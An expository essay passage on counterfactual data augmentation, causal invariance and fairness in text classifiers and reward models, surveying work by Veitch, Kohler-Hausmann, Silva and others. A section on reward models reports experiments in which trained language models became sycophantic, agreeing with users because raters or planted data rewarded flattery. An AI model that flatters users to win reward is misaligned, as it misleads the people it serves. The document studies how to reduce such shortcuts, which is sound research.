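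With the strong penalty, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary classifier had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals and that none of the 20 did. Accuracy on the standard test set was almost the same for every method, so that test would not have revealed the problem. A developer who leaves certain pairs out of training therefore cannot assume that the model will not be invariant on them. The judgement that an attribute is irrelevant has to hold wherever the model extends the invariance, including on the texts that the developer left out.

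### When the attribute should change the answer

Suppose a model reads notes about 30-year-old patients with abdominal pain and decides whether they need a pregnancy test before a CT scan. For simplicity, assume every woman needs one and no man does. A developer worried about sex bias copies each note with the patient's sex swapped and keeps the original label. With 300 women and 700 men in the original notes, the counts are as follows.

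| Patient in the note | Original notes: test / no test | With swapped copies: test / no test |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 300 / 0 | 300 / 700 |
| Man | 0 / 700 | 300 / 700 |

In the augmented data, 30% of the notes about women and 30% of the notes about men are labeled "test". The most accurate classifier for these data always predicts "no test". It is invariant to sex, but all 300 women go without the test. The argument for augmentation holds only if the attribute does not cause the label. Here sex does cause the label, so the original label is wrong on every copy.

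The right training example for this question is a label-flipping pair, but for a different question about the same notes, such as whether the patient's pain deserves treatment, it would be a label-preserving pair. Developers therefore have to judge an attribute's relevance question by question, as Demir and colleagues did when they labelled each of their prompt pairs. Without such judgements, a count of how often a medical model's answers change with the patient's gender, like those in a later section, mixes errors with correct adjustments. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) observe in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that medical researchers often consider it acceptable to use race or gender, for instance in prostate cancer screening.

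A causal graph does not settle the question either. Kusner and colleagues describe loan applicants whose race affects their chance of default because prejudiced employers refuse to hire them. The graph has the same form as in the medical example, with an arrow from the attribute to the outcome. Yet Kusner and colleagues want the lender to disregard the difference, since it results from people being punished for something outside their control. The reasons for treating the two cases differently are moral and open to dispute. Silva acknowledges that the risk of default remains real whatever the lender disregards, and that a failed loan can hurt the borrower. He suggests that governments, charities and banks should bear more of the cost of failure.

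The choice is more complicated for language models because an answer has many properties, and the developer has to decide which of them should stay the same when an attribute changes. If a user asks whether two drugs interact and mentions being a pharmacist, the model can reasonably reply in more technical terms, but the user's profession has no bearing on whether the drugs interact. A label-preserving pair that uses the same target answer with and without the mention of the profession would teach the model to ignore the user's expertise altogether.

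### Whether race or sex can change on its own

Counterfactual fairness assumes that it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race or sex while keeping everything else about them the same, apart from the effects of that change. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this does not make sense for race. She argues that racial categories are products of slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, and that they shape how people interpret a person's other characteristics. Researchers who treat race as something that can vary between otherwise identical people have to reduce it to its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name. Her objection differs from the usual practical one, which is that no experimenter can assign people a race.

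She also argues that calling an action "discrimination" both describes and condemns it. A difference in outcomes between two versions of a person is therefore not enough to establish discrimination. Establishing it also requires an account of the social practices that make up the category and a theory of fair treatment.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises the objection against causal graphs. Its main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it vanished within departments. The standard graph has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. Drawing it this way assumes modularity, meaning that changing one causal mechanism leaves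 the others unchanged.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare sex to Catholicism. In a modular graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. They argue that this is absurd because such practices partly constitute Catholicism, even though an individual Catholic can skip Mass. In the same way, the association of mathematics with men is part of what makes sex socially significant, and sex would be a different category in a world without it.

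By the same reasoning, an admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind but would not be discriminating in the usual sense, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were routinely steered away from mathematics, the category would acquire a social meaning, and rejecting them would be discrimination in the usual sense.

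Kasirzadeh and Smart raise a related difficulty about meaning. Consider the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." Its truth depends on what makes someone Latina and on which imagined Noras count as similar enough to the real one. A Nora with the same school, neighbourhood and parents might get a different decision from one whose whole life had gone differently. The causal theorist Judea Pearl suggests that people can agree on similarity because they share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people see the social world from different positions and form different models of it. They recommend that developers state which conception of race they use, what they hold fixed and why.

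These objections matter when someone edits a biography to change its subject from a man to a woman. If the subject's occupation is an effect of gender, a full counterfactual might have to change the occupation too. If the occupation is part of what gender means in that society, there may be no fact about which occupation the "same" person would have had.

### Changing a signal instead of a person

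One reply is that experiments on discrimination never need to change anyone's race. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that readers associate with either Black or white people, and the names affected how often employers called back. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that this experiment changed a signal of race. He argues that a causal claim makes sense only if the supposed cause can be varied independently of the person's other properties. Experimenters can vary the name on a résumé in this way, even if they cannot vary race.

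A similar proposal replaces race with the decision-maker's perception of race. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), this has become the predominant view in research on causal inference. Weinberger agrees that it describes part of what the résumé experiment tests, but he does not think perceived race can simply replace race in a causal graph. Earlier discrimination may have affected an applicant's qualifications, and the current employer's perception cannot explain that. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the proposal, arguing that one must say what race is before one can say what someone perceives as race.

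Counterfactual pairs of texts are signal manipulations, and Garg and colleagues defend their method on the grounds that it changes words, not anyone's identity. The effect of replacing "straight" with "gay" on a classifier's score is well defined, and we can measure it by running the classifier on both sentences. The objection that race or sex cannot vary alone therefore has less force against a test of a text model than against a claim about a person's life.

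The reply leaves two problems open. Kohler-Hausmann's point about interpretation still applies, since a name can change how a reader interprets the rest of a résumé. A measured difference also does not show whether the model is wrong to respond to the word. Weinberger himself holds that whether something counts as a signal of race depends on sociological and normative questions as well as causal ones.

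### Allowing some causal paths and forbidding others

Another reply is that an attribute can influence an outcome in both acceptable and unacceptable ways. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness forbid some causal routes from the attribute to the decision and allow others. An essay from Phenomenal World (2019) describes the procedure as changing the value of race at the top of a causal diagram, following the effects down each path, and keeping only the effects on paths "deemed 'fair.'"

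The Berkeley case illustrates the calculation. Let S be an applicant's sex, D(s) the department the applicant would choose if their sex were s, and A the admission decision. The natural direct effect of changing s to s′ is

```
E[ A(S = s′, D = D(s)) ]  −  E[ A(S = s, D = D(s)) ]
```

This comparison changes only the sex that the admissions office sees and keeps each applicant's department the same. Suppose that applicants of either sex have a 50% chance of admission in ordinary departments and a 30% chance in competitive ones, and that 60% of women and 30% of men choose a competitive one. Overall, 38% of women and 44% of men are admitted. The total effect of sex is six percentage points, and the direct effect is zero. The process passes a test that allows sex to affect admission through department choice, but fails one that forbids this.

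Anyone who writes an instruction to edit a text is also deciding which attributes should not matter. Changing only the name on a résumé that lists "captain of the women's chess club" tests the effect of the name alone, while changing the club as well tests the combined effect of the name and whatever the reader infers from the club. A model trained on pairs that differ only in the name may still penalise the club.

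Path-specific methods do not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that some of these routes cannot be separated. They also require more knowledge than the basic definition, since a developer must know the causal graph and decide which of its arrows are acceptable. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) criticises the idea that race can be switched on and off without affecting anything else, and notes that path-specific methods also make assumptions about the graph. Even so, these methods make disagreement more useful, because people who disagree about whether admissions were fair can at least identify department choice as the point in dispute.

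### Whether equal rates are enough

Developers could avoid most of these difficulties if counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, as Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. Demographic parity requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in every group, which anyone can check without a causal model.

Their argument has two halves. In the first half, they assume that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. A predictor that uses only these variables and does not respond to the attribute must then produce the same distribution of predictions in each group. In the second, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the person's background variable. A new predictor that repeats this variable cannot change when the attribute changes, so it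 is counterfactually fair in the model they have constructed.

Silva accepts the first half for the simplest causal graphs, but it fails in others. For example, the 2017 definition lets a predictor use a cause of the protected attribute, and the predictions can then differ on average between groups.

He rejects the second half with a counterexample. Suppose each person has two potential test scores, X₀ as a member of group 0 and X₁ as a member of group 1, but receives only one of them. Both are normally distributed, with correlation ρ, and group membership is independent of the pair. A predictor reports how many standard deviations a person scored above their own group's average. Its outputs have the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity.

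Suppose someone in group 0 scored one standard deviation above average, so the predictor outputs 1. If this person had belonged to group 1, the output would have followed a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². That output is certain to be 1 only if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, the output would have been 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. ρ cannot be estimated from observations or experiments, because nobody receives both scores.

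The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they start from a predictor alone and build a causal model of their choice, and they cite an earlier proof that the equivalence can fail when the causal model is fixed in advance. They show that the predictor is fair in some causal model, while Silva asks whether it is fair in the model that describes the world. Silva's question is the relevant one for counterfactual pairs, because a developer who edits a text claims to know what that text would have been if the attribute had been different.

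For example, a toxicity classifier could flag 10% of comments about each of two religions and still classify many individual comments differently when an editor swaps one religion for the other. The statistical conditions an invariant model must satisfy across groups depend on how the text and the label are causally related, as the next section explains.

### Opposing political topics as pairs

A recent training method raises the question of what counts as a counterfactual pair. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) study language models that treat left-wing and right-wing topics differently without openly taking sides. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long, detailed critique. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and instead criticised particular laws and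 movements.

They built a test from 50 pairs of topics, including Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. Five prompt templates, such as "Argue that X is bad", and four value words give 1,000 pairs of prompts. Another language model then judges the responses on two metrics:

- *Sentiment Consistency* measures how similar the rhetoric is. The judge reads both responses together and looks for 38 techniques, such as hedging the claims of one side more heavily.
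- *Helpfulness Consistency* measures how directly and substantively the model answers. The judge scores each response separately, and the metric is the average.

A model could do well on the first metric by evading every question, and on the second by agreeing with whatever the prompt asserts, so Phan and colleagues require both. The second metric does not strictly measure consistency, because a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would have the same average as one that half-helped both.

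Political Consistency Training uses reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts, half for helpfulness and half for sentiment. The helpfulness prompts are questions about how good or bad a position or figure is, and a judge rewards substantive answers. The sentiment prompts are requests to "Tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two reference answers in advance, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge rates the model's answer from 1 to 5 by where it falls between the two, and the reward is highest at the midpoint. This reward is then multiplied by a helpfulness score. A balanced, substantive answer gets 12 points, a substantive answer with a slight slant gets 6, and a balanced but evasive answer gets 4.

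| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained 14-billion-parameter model had the best average on both metrics, but Grok 4.1 Fast had higher Sentiment Consistency on two of the five templates. Training and evaluation used different judges but the same list of rhetorical techniques. With three other judges, the trained model's Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45.2% to 59.8%, still higher than that of every other model tested.

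A separate test with differently worded requests gives stronger evidence that the effect generalises. The trained model's score on Anthropic's public benchmark of political even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. Instructions alone did less, as adding Anthropic's even-handedness instructions to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its Sentiment Consistency to 50.8% but lowered its Helpfulness Consistency to 52.4%.

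Under the definition used so far, prompts about Obama and Reagan are not a counterfactual pair. Replacing one name with the other changes the person's policies, record and historical period as well as his political side. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies especially strongly here, because Reagan's conservatism is part of what made him the political figure he was, so there is no left-wing version of Reagan for Obama to represent. The correct answers also differ, since evidence against one president's policies is not evidence against the other's.

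Phan and colleagues want to hold the model's manner constant, meaning its willingness to answer, its hedging and its choice of loaded words. This is reasonable, but the evidence can justify a difference in manner too. If one side's claim has much better support, a careful writer hedges the other side's claim more. The list of techniques includes false balance, or giving equal weight to unequal arguments. A judge who compares two responses therefore has to estimate how much difference the facts warrant, and the pairing cannot provide that estimate.

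The training method avoids part of this problem because it never compares the responses to two opposing topics. It rewards each answer separately and judges sentiment against the midpoint between two slanted answers about the same topic, so the outcome depends on where those reference answers lie. Phan and colleagues warn that a model trained on lopsided references would learn a lopsided idea of balance, and they checked four candidate models before choosing Gemini to write the references. In 55.4% of the pairs that GPT-5.5 wrote, the left-wing and right-wing answers were barely distinguishable or indistinguishable.

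A stricter counterfactual pair would keep a policy proposal word for word and change only the party that put it forward. The evidence for and against the proposal would then be the same in both prompts, so a difference in hedging would be much harder to justify. But such pairs would test only for bias towards a party's name, and would miss the unequal treatment of Christianity and Islam that Phan and colleagues found.

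## Whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text

A model that ignores an attribute can still give different average scores to texts with different values of it. Whether the averages should differ depends on the causal graph, which is the second premise of the argument for augmentation. The earlier version of that argument assumed that the label causes the core features, as an illness produces the contents of a medical note. With human preference labels, the text usually causes the label, because a rater reads an answer and then judges it. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) worked out how the direction of causation matters.

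X and Y are again the text and its label. Z is the attribute that should not matter, called C in the argument for augmentation, and X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′,

```
f( X(z) ) = f( X(z′) )
```

except in cases that have probability zero. The condition applies to each text separately, so a model that raises some scores and lowers others by the same total does not satisfy it.

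### Three parts of a text

Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts by their causal links to the attribute and the label. One part is unaffected by the attribute, another has no causal link to the label, and the third, which can be called the shared part, is linked to both. The division doesn't require a list of the words or themes in each part. It is useful because a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the unaffected part.

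In their example of text that causes the label, shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it is helpful. Y is the number of helpful votes, and Z is the review's sentiment. A developer might want the predicted helpfulness to stay the same when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". The review's topic could belong to the unaffected part. Its length could belong to the shared part, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which helps readers more.

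In one example of a label that causes the text, Y is the star rating that a reviewer gives a film, and Z is the film's genre. The reviewer has an opinion and writes the review to express it. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, should not change the predicted rating. Researchers call this anti-causal prediction, because the model infers a cause from its effect. Predicting helpfulness votes from a review is causal prediction, because the review affects the votes.

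In both settings, confounding or selection can also link the attribute to the label. If books attract more positive reviews than clothes, and book buyers are more likely to vote a review helpful, product type is a common cause of sentiment and votes. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films attract that many only when they are excellent, selection links genre to rating.

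Veitch and colleagues introduced the "purely spurious" condition mentioned earlier. It holds when the attribute and the part of the text that the attribute doesn't affect contain all the information the text provides about the label. The length of an enthusiastic review breaks this condition if length makes the review more helpful.

### A different observable test for each graph

Ordinary datasets do not contain counterfactual versions of their texts, so nobody can check the definition on them directly. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data, provided the dataset records Z or a stand-in for it.

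| Causal direction | Source of the link between Y and Z | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding, selection or both | Predictions independent of Z among texts with the same label |
| Text causes label | Confounding, no selection | Predictions independent of Z overall |
| Text causes label | Selection, no confounding, purely spurious | Predictions independent of Z among texts with the same label |

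If the text causes the label and the data contain both confounding and selection, the theorem provides no test.

An example shows why the conditions differ. Suppose half of a set of film reviews are favourable, and comedies account for 80% of the favourable reviews and 20% of the unfavourable ones. Warm language appears in 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones, whatever the genre. A model that uses only warm language is invariant to genre, but it predicts a favourable rating for 74% of comedies and 26% of other films because the comedies in the dataset received better ratings. Among favourable reviews, its predictions are correct 90% of the time for both groups, as the theorem requires.

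Now suppose that half of positive product reviews and half of negative ones are clearly written. Because of the generous book buyers, readers vote 90% of clear positive reviews and 50% of unclear positive ones helpful, compared with 50% of clear negative reviews and 10% of unclear negative ones. A model that looks only at clarity predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so its predictions are independent of sentiment overall, but not among reviews with the same label. Of the reviews that readers found helpful, 64% of the positive ones are clear, compared with 83% of the negative ones, because a negative review needed clarity more to win votes.

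Fairness research calls independence overall demographic parity, and independence among cases with the same label equalized odds. If Z is a person's race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, so the theorem implies that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies one criterion or the other, depending on the graph. Veitch and colleagues suggest that a developer could start with counterfactual fairness as the basic aim and derive the statistical criterion from it, but they leave open whether this is ethically sound.

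Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, added a third criterion, calibration, which requires the label to be equally common in each group among cases with the same prediction. They matched each criterion to a way in which data become biased:

- *Measurement error* corresponds to demographic parity. An example is crime data in which race affects whether the police report an offence but not whether anyone commits it.
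- *Selection on the label* corresponds to equalized odds. Laboratory results, for instance, exist mainly for people whom someone thought ill enough to test and who had access to testing.
- *Selection on the predictors* corresponds to calibration, as when a bank has repayment records only for people whose finances and background led them to become its customers.

They tested the theory on census data about income, to which they added an artificial protected group and each of the three biases. With measurement error, the counterfactually fair predictor had a demographic parity gap of 0.0005 and a calibration gap of 0.82. A developer who audited this predictor for calibration would have concluded it was badly biased. On data without the measurement error, the counterfactually fair predictor was 82.0% accurate, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary predictor. The two were equally accurate when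 the bias came from selection on the predictors.

### Why a model can pass the test without being invariant

Passing the test that fits its graph is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be invariant. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons why it is not sufficient. First, the test compares groups of texts, while the definition of invariance compares each text with its own counterfactual. Second, independence in the data does not prove that the attribute has no effect, since the training data may lack some values of the attribute, or an unrecorded common cause may hide its influence.

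Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, measured how wide this gap can be. They derived the same independence conditions under weaker assumptions, so their work supports the theorem while limiting what anyone can conclude from a passed test. In their simplest example, an attribute with two values affects an output with two values, 0 and 1. Let p be the share of cases with output 0, which is the same in both groups, so the output passes the test for independence. Let λ be the share of cases that would have output 0 under either value of the attribute. Then

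```
share of cases that the attribute never changes = 1 − 2p + 2λ,
where max(0, 2p − 1) ≤ λ ≤ p
```

The data reveal p but not λ. If p is one half, the share could be anything from 0 to 1.

The overall rates can narrow the range. By the same formula, the toxicity classifier imagined earlier, which flags 10% of comments about each of two religions, could change its output on at most 20% of them when an editor swaps the religions. This limit comes entirely from the rates, not from the independence. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions guarantees any minimum degree of invariance. They also prove that, among causal models with discrete variables that satisfy these conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over them would almost never be invariant.

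Anthis and Veitch describe counterfactual fairness as equivalent to the matching criterion. This equivalence assumes faithfulness, meaning that no effects cancel exactly. The assumption is reasonable for many natural processes but harder to defend for a model trained to satisfy the criterion. Silva compares building a predictor to achieve demographic parity with deliberately creating an unfaithful distribution, because one route from the attribute to the prediction can offset another. Training with a penalty for unequal averages rewards any solution that equalises them, including one in which effects cancel.

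Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects every variable, the function must be constant. This is a serious obstacle for a lender who believes that race has shaped everything in an applicant's file. It matters less for a prompt to which someone has appended "I think the answer is B", because the question itself is unchanged and the model can still use it.

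### What happened when the penalty did not match the graph

To train models towards the conditions of Theorem 3.2, Veitch and colleagues added one of two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

```
marginal penalty    = D( f(X) when Z = 0,  f(X) when Z = 1 )

conditional penalty = D( f(X) when Z = 0, Y = 0,  f(X) when Z = 1, Y = 0 )
                    + D( f(X) when Z = 0, Y = 1,  f(X) when Z = 1, Y = 1 )
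```

D is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The marginal penalty is suitable when the text causes the label and confounding is the only problem, while the conditional penalty is suitable for the other two rows of the table. The experiments used BERT, a language model that was then a standard starting point for text classifiers.

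In a synthetic test, the researchers added a meaningless attribute to Amazon clothing reviews by replacing "the" and "and" with "thexxxxx" and "andxxxxx" in some reviews and using a different suffix in the rest. They then resampled the reviews so that the suffix predicted whether the rating was high or low. They treated these data as anti-causal, reasoning that a reviewer writes the text to explain the score. Because they controlled the suffixes, they could produce an exact counterfactual of every test review. Swapping the suffix changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of cases with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews.

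The researchers also used unaltered reviews, with the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment. One group of models predicted helpfulness votes, which the text causes. Another predicted whether the product carried the tag "Clothing", which influences what the reviewer writes. To test invariance, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made the predictions less sensitive to these changes in both tasks. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the predictions more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

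The film example suggests why. In the clothing task, the tag applied to 70% of the reviews with one sentiment and 30% of those with the other. A model that ignored sentiment and recognised clothing well would therefore give the two groups different average predictions, which would incur the marginal penalty. One way to avoid the penalty is to require stronger evidence of clothing from one group than from the other, but this makes the prediction depend on sentiment.

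Another test used natural language inference data in which words such as "not" are unusually common in contradictory sentence pairs. Annotators had received a label and written a sentence to fit it, so the label caused the text. The conditional penalty substantially raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation but slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement.

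These results support matching the penalty to the graph, though on a narrow set of tasks. In the helpfulness task, the researchers created the association with sentiment themselves by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. The adjective swaps covered only one of the ways a reviewer can express sentiment.

### When invariance carries over to new data

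Theorem 4.2 concerns training and deployment data that have the same causal graph and the same overall frequency of each label, and differ only in the confounding or selection that links the attribute to the label. Under any of three conditions, the most accurate invariant predictor for the training data is also the most accurate invariant predictor for the deployment data:

- The label causes the text.
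- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and it comes from selection without confounding.
- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and it comes from confounding without selection. The unaffected part of the text and the confounder must also contribute to the label additively.

When the label causes the text, the proof follows from Bayes' rule. Each label has the same frequency in both datasets and produces the unaffected part of the text in the same way. The probability of each label given the unaffected part is therefore also the same, so the best prediction does not change.

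Additivity matters for confounded data because the confounder can otherwise change how the text relates to the label. If book buyers vote for clear reviews and clothes buyers don't care about clarity, the link between clarity and votes depends on the share of readers who buy books. A model trained mostly on book reviews would give clarity too much weight on a site that sells clothes, even if it ignored sentiment.

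In their experiments on unaltered reviews, Veitch and colleagues trained models on data with one correlation between sentiment and the label, then tested them on data with other correlations. The accuracy of the unpenalised models fell sharply as the correlation reversed, and on helpfulness votes it dropped below chance. Models with the matching penalty were slightly less accurate than the unpenalised models on data like their training data, but more accurate on the shifted data.

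The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another. Theorem 4.4 shows that a predictor that is not invariant can have a better worst case. Suppose the phrase "I laughed from start to finish" appears only in favourable reviews of comedies. Changing the film's genre would remove the phrase, so an invariant model cannot use it. But a model that used it would be more accurate in every dataset with this causal structure, because every review that contains the phrase is favourable. Requiring invariance therefore reduces accuracy when the shared part of the text is informative. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor also has the best worst case if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and every value of the attribute occurs with more than one label. In the earlier argument for augmentation, the same conclusion followed from the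 assumption that all the useful information was in the core features.

### Finding the direction from how people made the data

The causal direction of a task depends on how its data were collected, not on the task's name. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) offers a practical rule: if people produced one item on the basis of another, the earlier item is usually the cause. For example, two datasets of messages labeled by intention can look identical but have opposite causal directions. The intention causes the text if the writer stated it before writing the message, whereas the text causes the label if someone else read the message and labeled its intention.

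The causal direction is uncertain even for star ratings, a standard example of a label that causes the text. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, point out that some reviewers choose a rating and then justify it, while others describe the experience, weigh it up and then choose one. An outside annotator who guesses the rating from the review follows a third process.

In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the first two kinds of reviewer using a psychological finding that quick judgements of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. They scored the sentiment of every sentence, then classified the review as the cause if the star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, and the rating as the cause if it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one. They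 classified the review as the cause for 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. This is weak evidence about any single review, since nobody asked the reviewers what they did, and someone who rated first could still write a balanced account. But it suggests that a large dataset can mix both directions, in which case neither graph describes all of it.

### Preference labels

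Preference data are easier to classify. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) models the prompt and the two answers as a treatment given to a rater, and the rater's choice as the outcome, so the text causes the label. Whether an invariant reward model should satisfy the marginal or the conditional test then depends on how the prompts, answers and raters were combined in the data.

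Confounding arises when people write their own prompts and then judge the answers. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other users do. Their expertise causes both the jargon and the approval. A reward model trained on data pooled from all users could learn to reward jargon for everyone.

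They studied the problem with a public dataset of human preferences in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The first group wrote ordinary requests, and the second wrote prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. The researchers used simulated labels for the missing combinations to vary how often a prompt matched its rater's objective. When it always matched, as in the original dataset, three reward model designs all scored below 55% on prompts of the opposite kind, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on those prompts rose as the researchers mixed the prompts more evenly between the objectives. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes this kind of confounding, but companies often collect preferences from users who ask their own questions.

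Raters' working conditions may be another confounder. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these conditions can change what raters notice, tolerate and reward, and presents this as a plausible, testable source of bias. This bias would produce a shortcut if, for example, raters saw the longest answers at the end of a shift, when they had become more lenient.

Filtering the comparisons introduces selection. Suppose a company discards comparisons in which the shorter answer won, assuming the raters were careless. Length would then predict the label better in the remaining data than in the raters' full set of judgements.

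In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied both penalties to reward models. In their test of sycophancy, a user suggested the correct answer to a question but expressed doubt. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred response 80% of the time and in front of the rejected response 20% of the time. They then used each reward model to train a language model and counted the test prompts on which all 50 sampled responses were sycophantic.

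| Reward model | Prompts with 50 sycophantic responses out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

Wang and colleagues drew a graph in which the text causes the label, derived the marginal penalty from it, and included the conditional penalty as a variant. The variant did better because of how they built the data. They added the phrase according to which response was preferred, so in this dataset the label caused that part of the text. Responses with the phrase were better on average, so an invariant reward model should have given them higher average scores, but the marginal penalty worked against this.

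No method was consistently best in their other tests. On film reviews with a planted link between a theme and a positive rating, the conditional penalty reduced the bias most but lowered average accuracy to about 59%, compared with 74% with no penalty and 88% with the marginal penalty. On a test of demographic discrimination, the marginal penalty scored better overall.

Any penalty that compares a reward model's scores across prompts faces an extra difficulty. Standard training uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, adding any function of the prompt to the rewards leaves the fit to the data unchanged. A gap in average reward between two sets of prompts may therefore have no meaning. In one of their training methods, Demir and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing scores only within a single prompt. They rewrite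 the demographic words in a response and score it under the other version of the prompt.

### What changes when a developer has pairs

A developer who has counterfactual pairs doesn't need to choose between the marginal and conditional penalties. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that training on the pairs also avoids the problem that a model can pass a test without being invariant.

Pairs have a further advantage when the unaffected part of the text is correlated with the attribute. The theorem's tests assume that any such correlation runs through the label, which Veitch and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. Length is a likely example, because a more capable model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate. A reward model that scored only accuracy would then still give longer answers higher scores on average. A marginal penalty on length would make its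 scores reflect accuracy less well, while a pair that presented the same content at two lengths would not.

The causal direction still affects which label the edited text should get. If a film reviewer's opinion came before the text, changing the genre doesn't change that opinion, so the copy should keep the original rating. If the label is a reader's reaction, such as a vote on whether a product review is helpful, the edit may change it. Suppose someone turns an enthusiastic product review into a hostile one. If the reviewer wrote in detail because they were enthusiastic, a full counterfactual would be shorter and less helpful, and copying the original label would be a mistake. The developer could hold the level of detail fixed, which narrows the attribute to the tone of the words, or collect new votes on the edited review.

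Collecting new judgements has its own problem when the raters are biased. If raters like flattery, they will prefer the flattering version of an answer to the plain one. Their choice correctly records how flattery affects them, but a reward model trained on it would learn to value flattery. The developer can prevent this by labelling the pair a tie, which replaces the judgement raters would have made with the one the developer thinks they should have made. Here flattery causes the recorded label but should not determine the right one, as in Anthis and Veitch's measurement-error graph.

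A developer building pairs for preference data has to know whether an existing label records the author's intention or a reader's reaction, and whether the attribute influenced that reaction. The developer also has to produce the edited text. Wang and colleagues used penalties instead because they considered it very hard to construct a 50-word counterfactual of a 100-word answer.

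## Whether an edited text is a true counterfactual

The third premise of the argument for augmentation is that the edits are faithful, meaning that each edited text is the one that would have existed if the attribute had been different. A developer can check that an edited text reads naturally, that the attribute has changed, and that the text resembles real texts with the new value, but no one can compare it with the true counterfactual, because nobody wrote that text.

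### Why data do not settle individual cases

Suppose researchers randomly give reviewers either a good or a faulty version of a product, and half of the reviewers in each group include a joke. Joking may be a fixed habit, so that half of the reviewers always joke and the rest never do. Or it may depend on the product, so that half joke only about good products and the rest only about faulty ones. Both explanations predict the same share of jokes in each group, so repeating the experiment with more people would not distinguish them. But they differ on whether each reviewer would have joked about the other version. A reviewer who joked about the good version would also have joked about the faulty one if joking is a habit, but not if it depends on the product. An editor who turns that review into a complaint must either keep the joke or delete it, and the data don't show which is correct.

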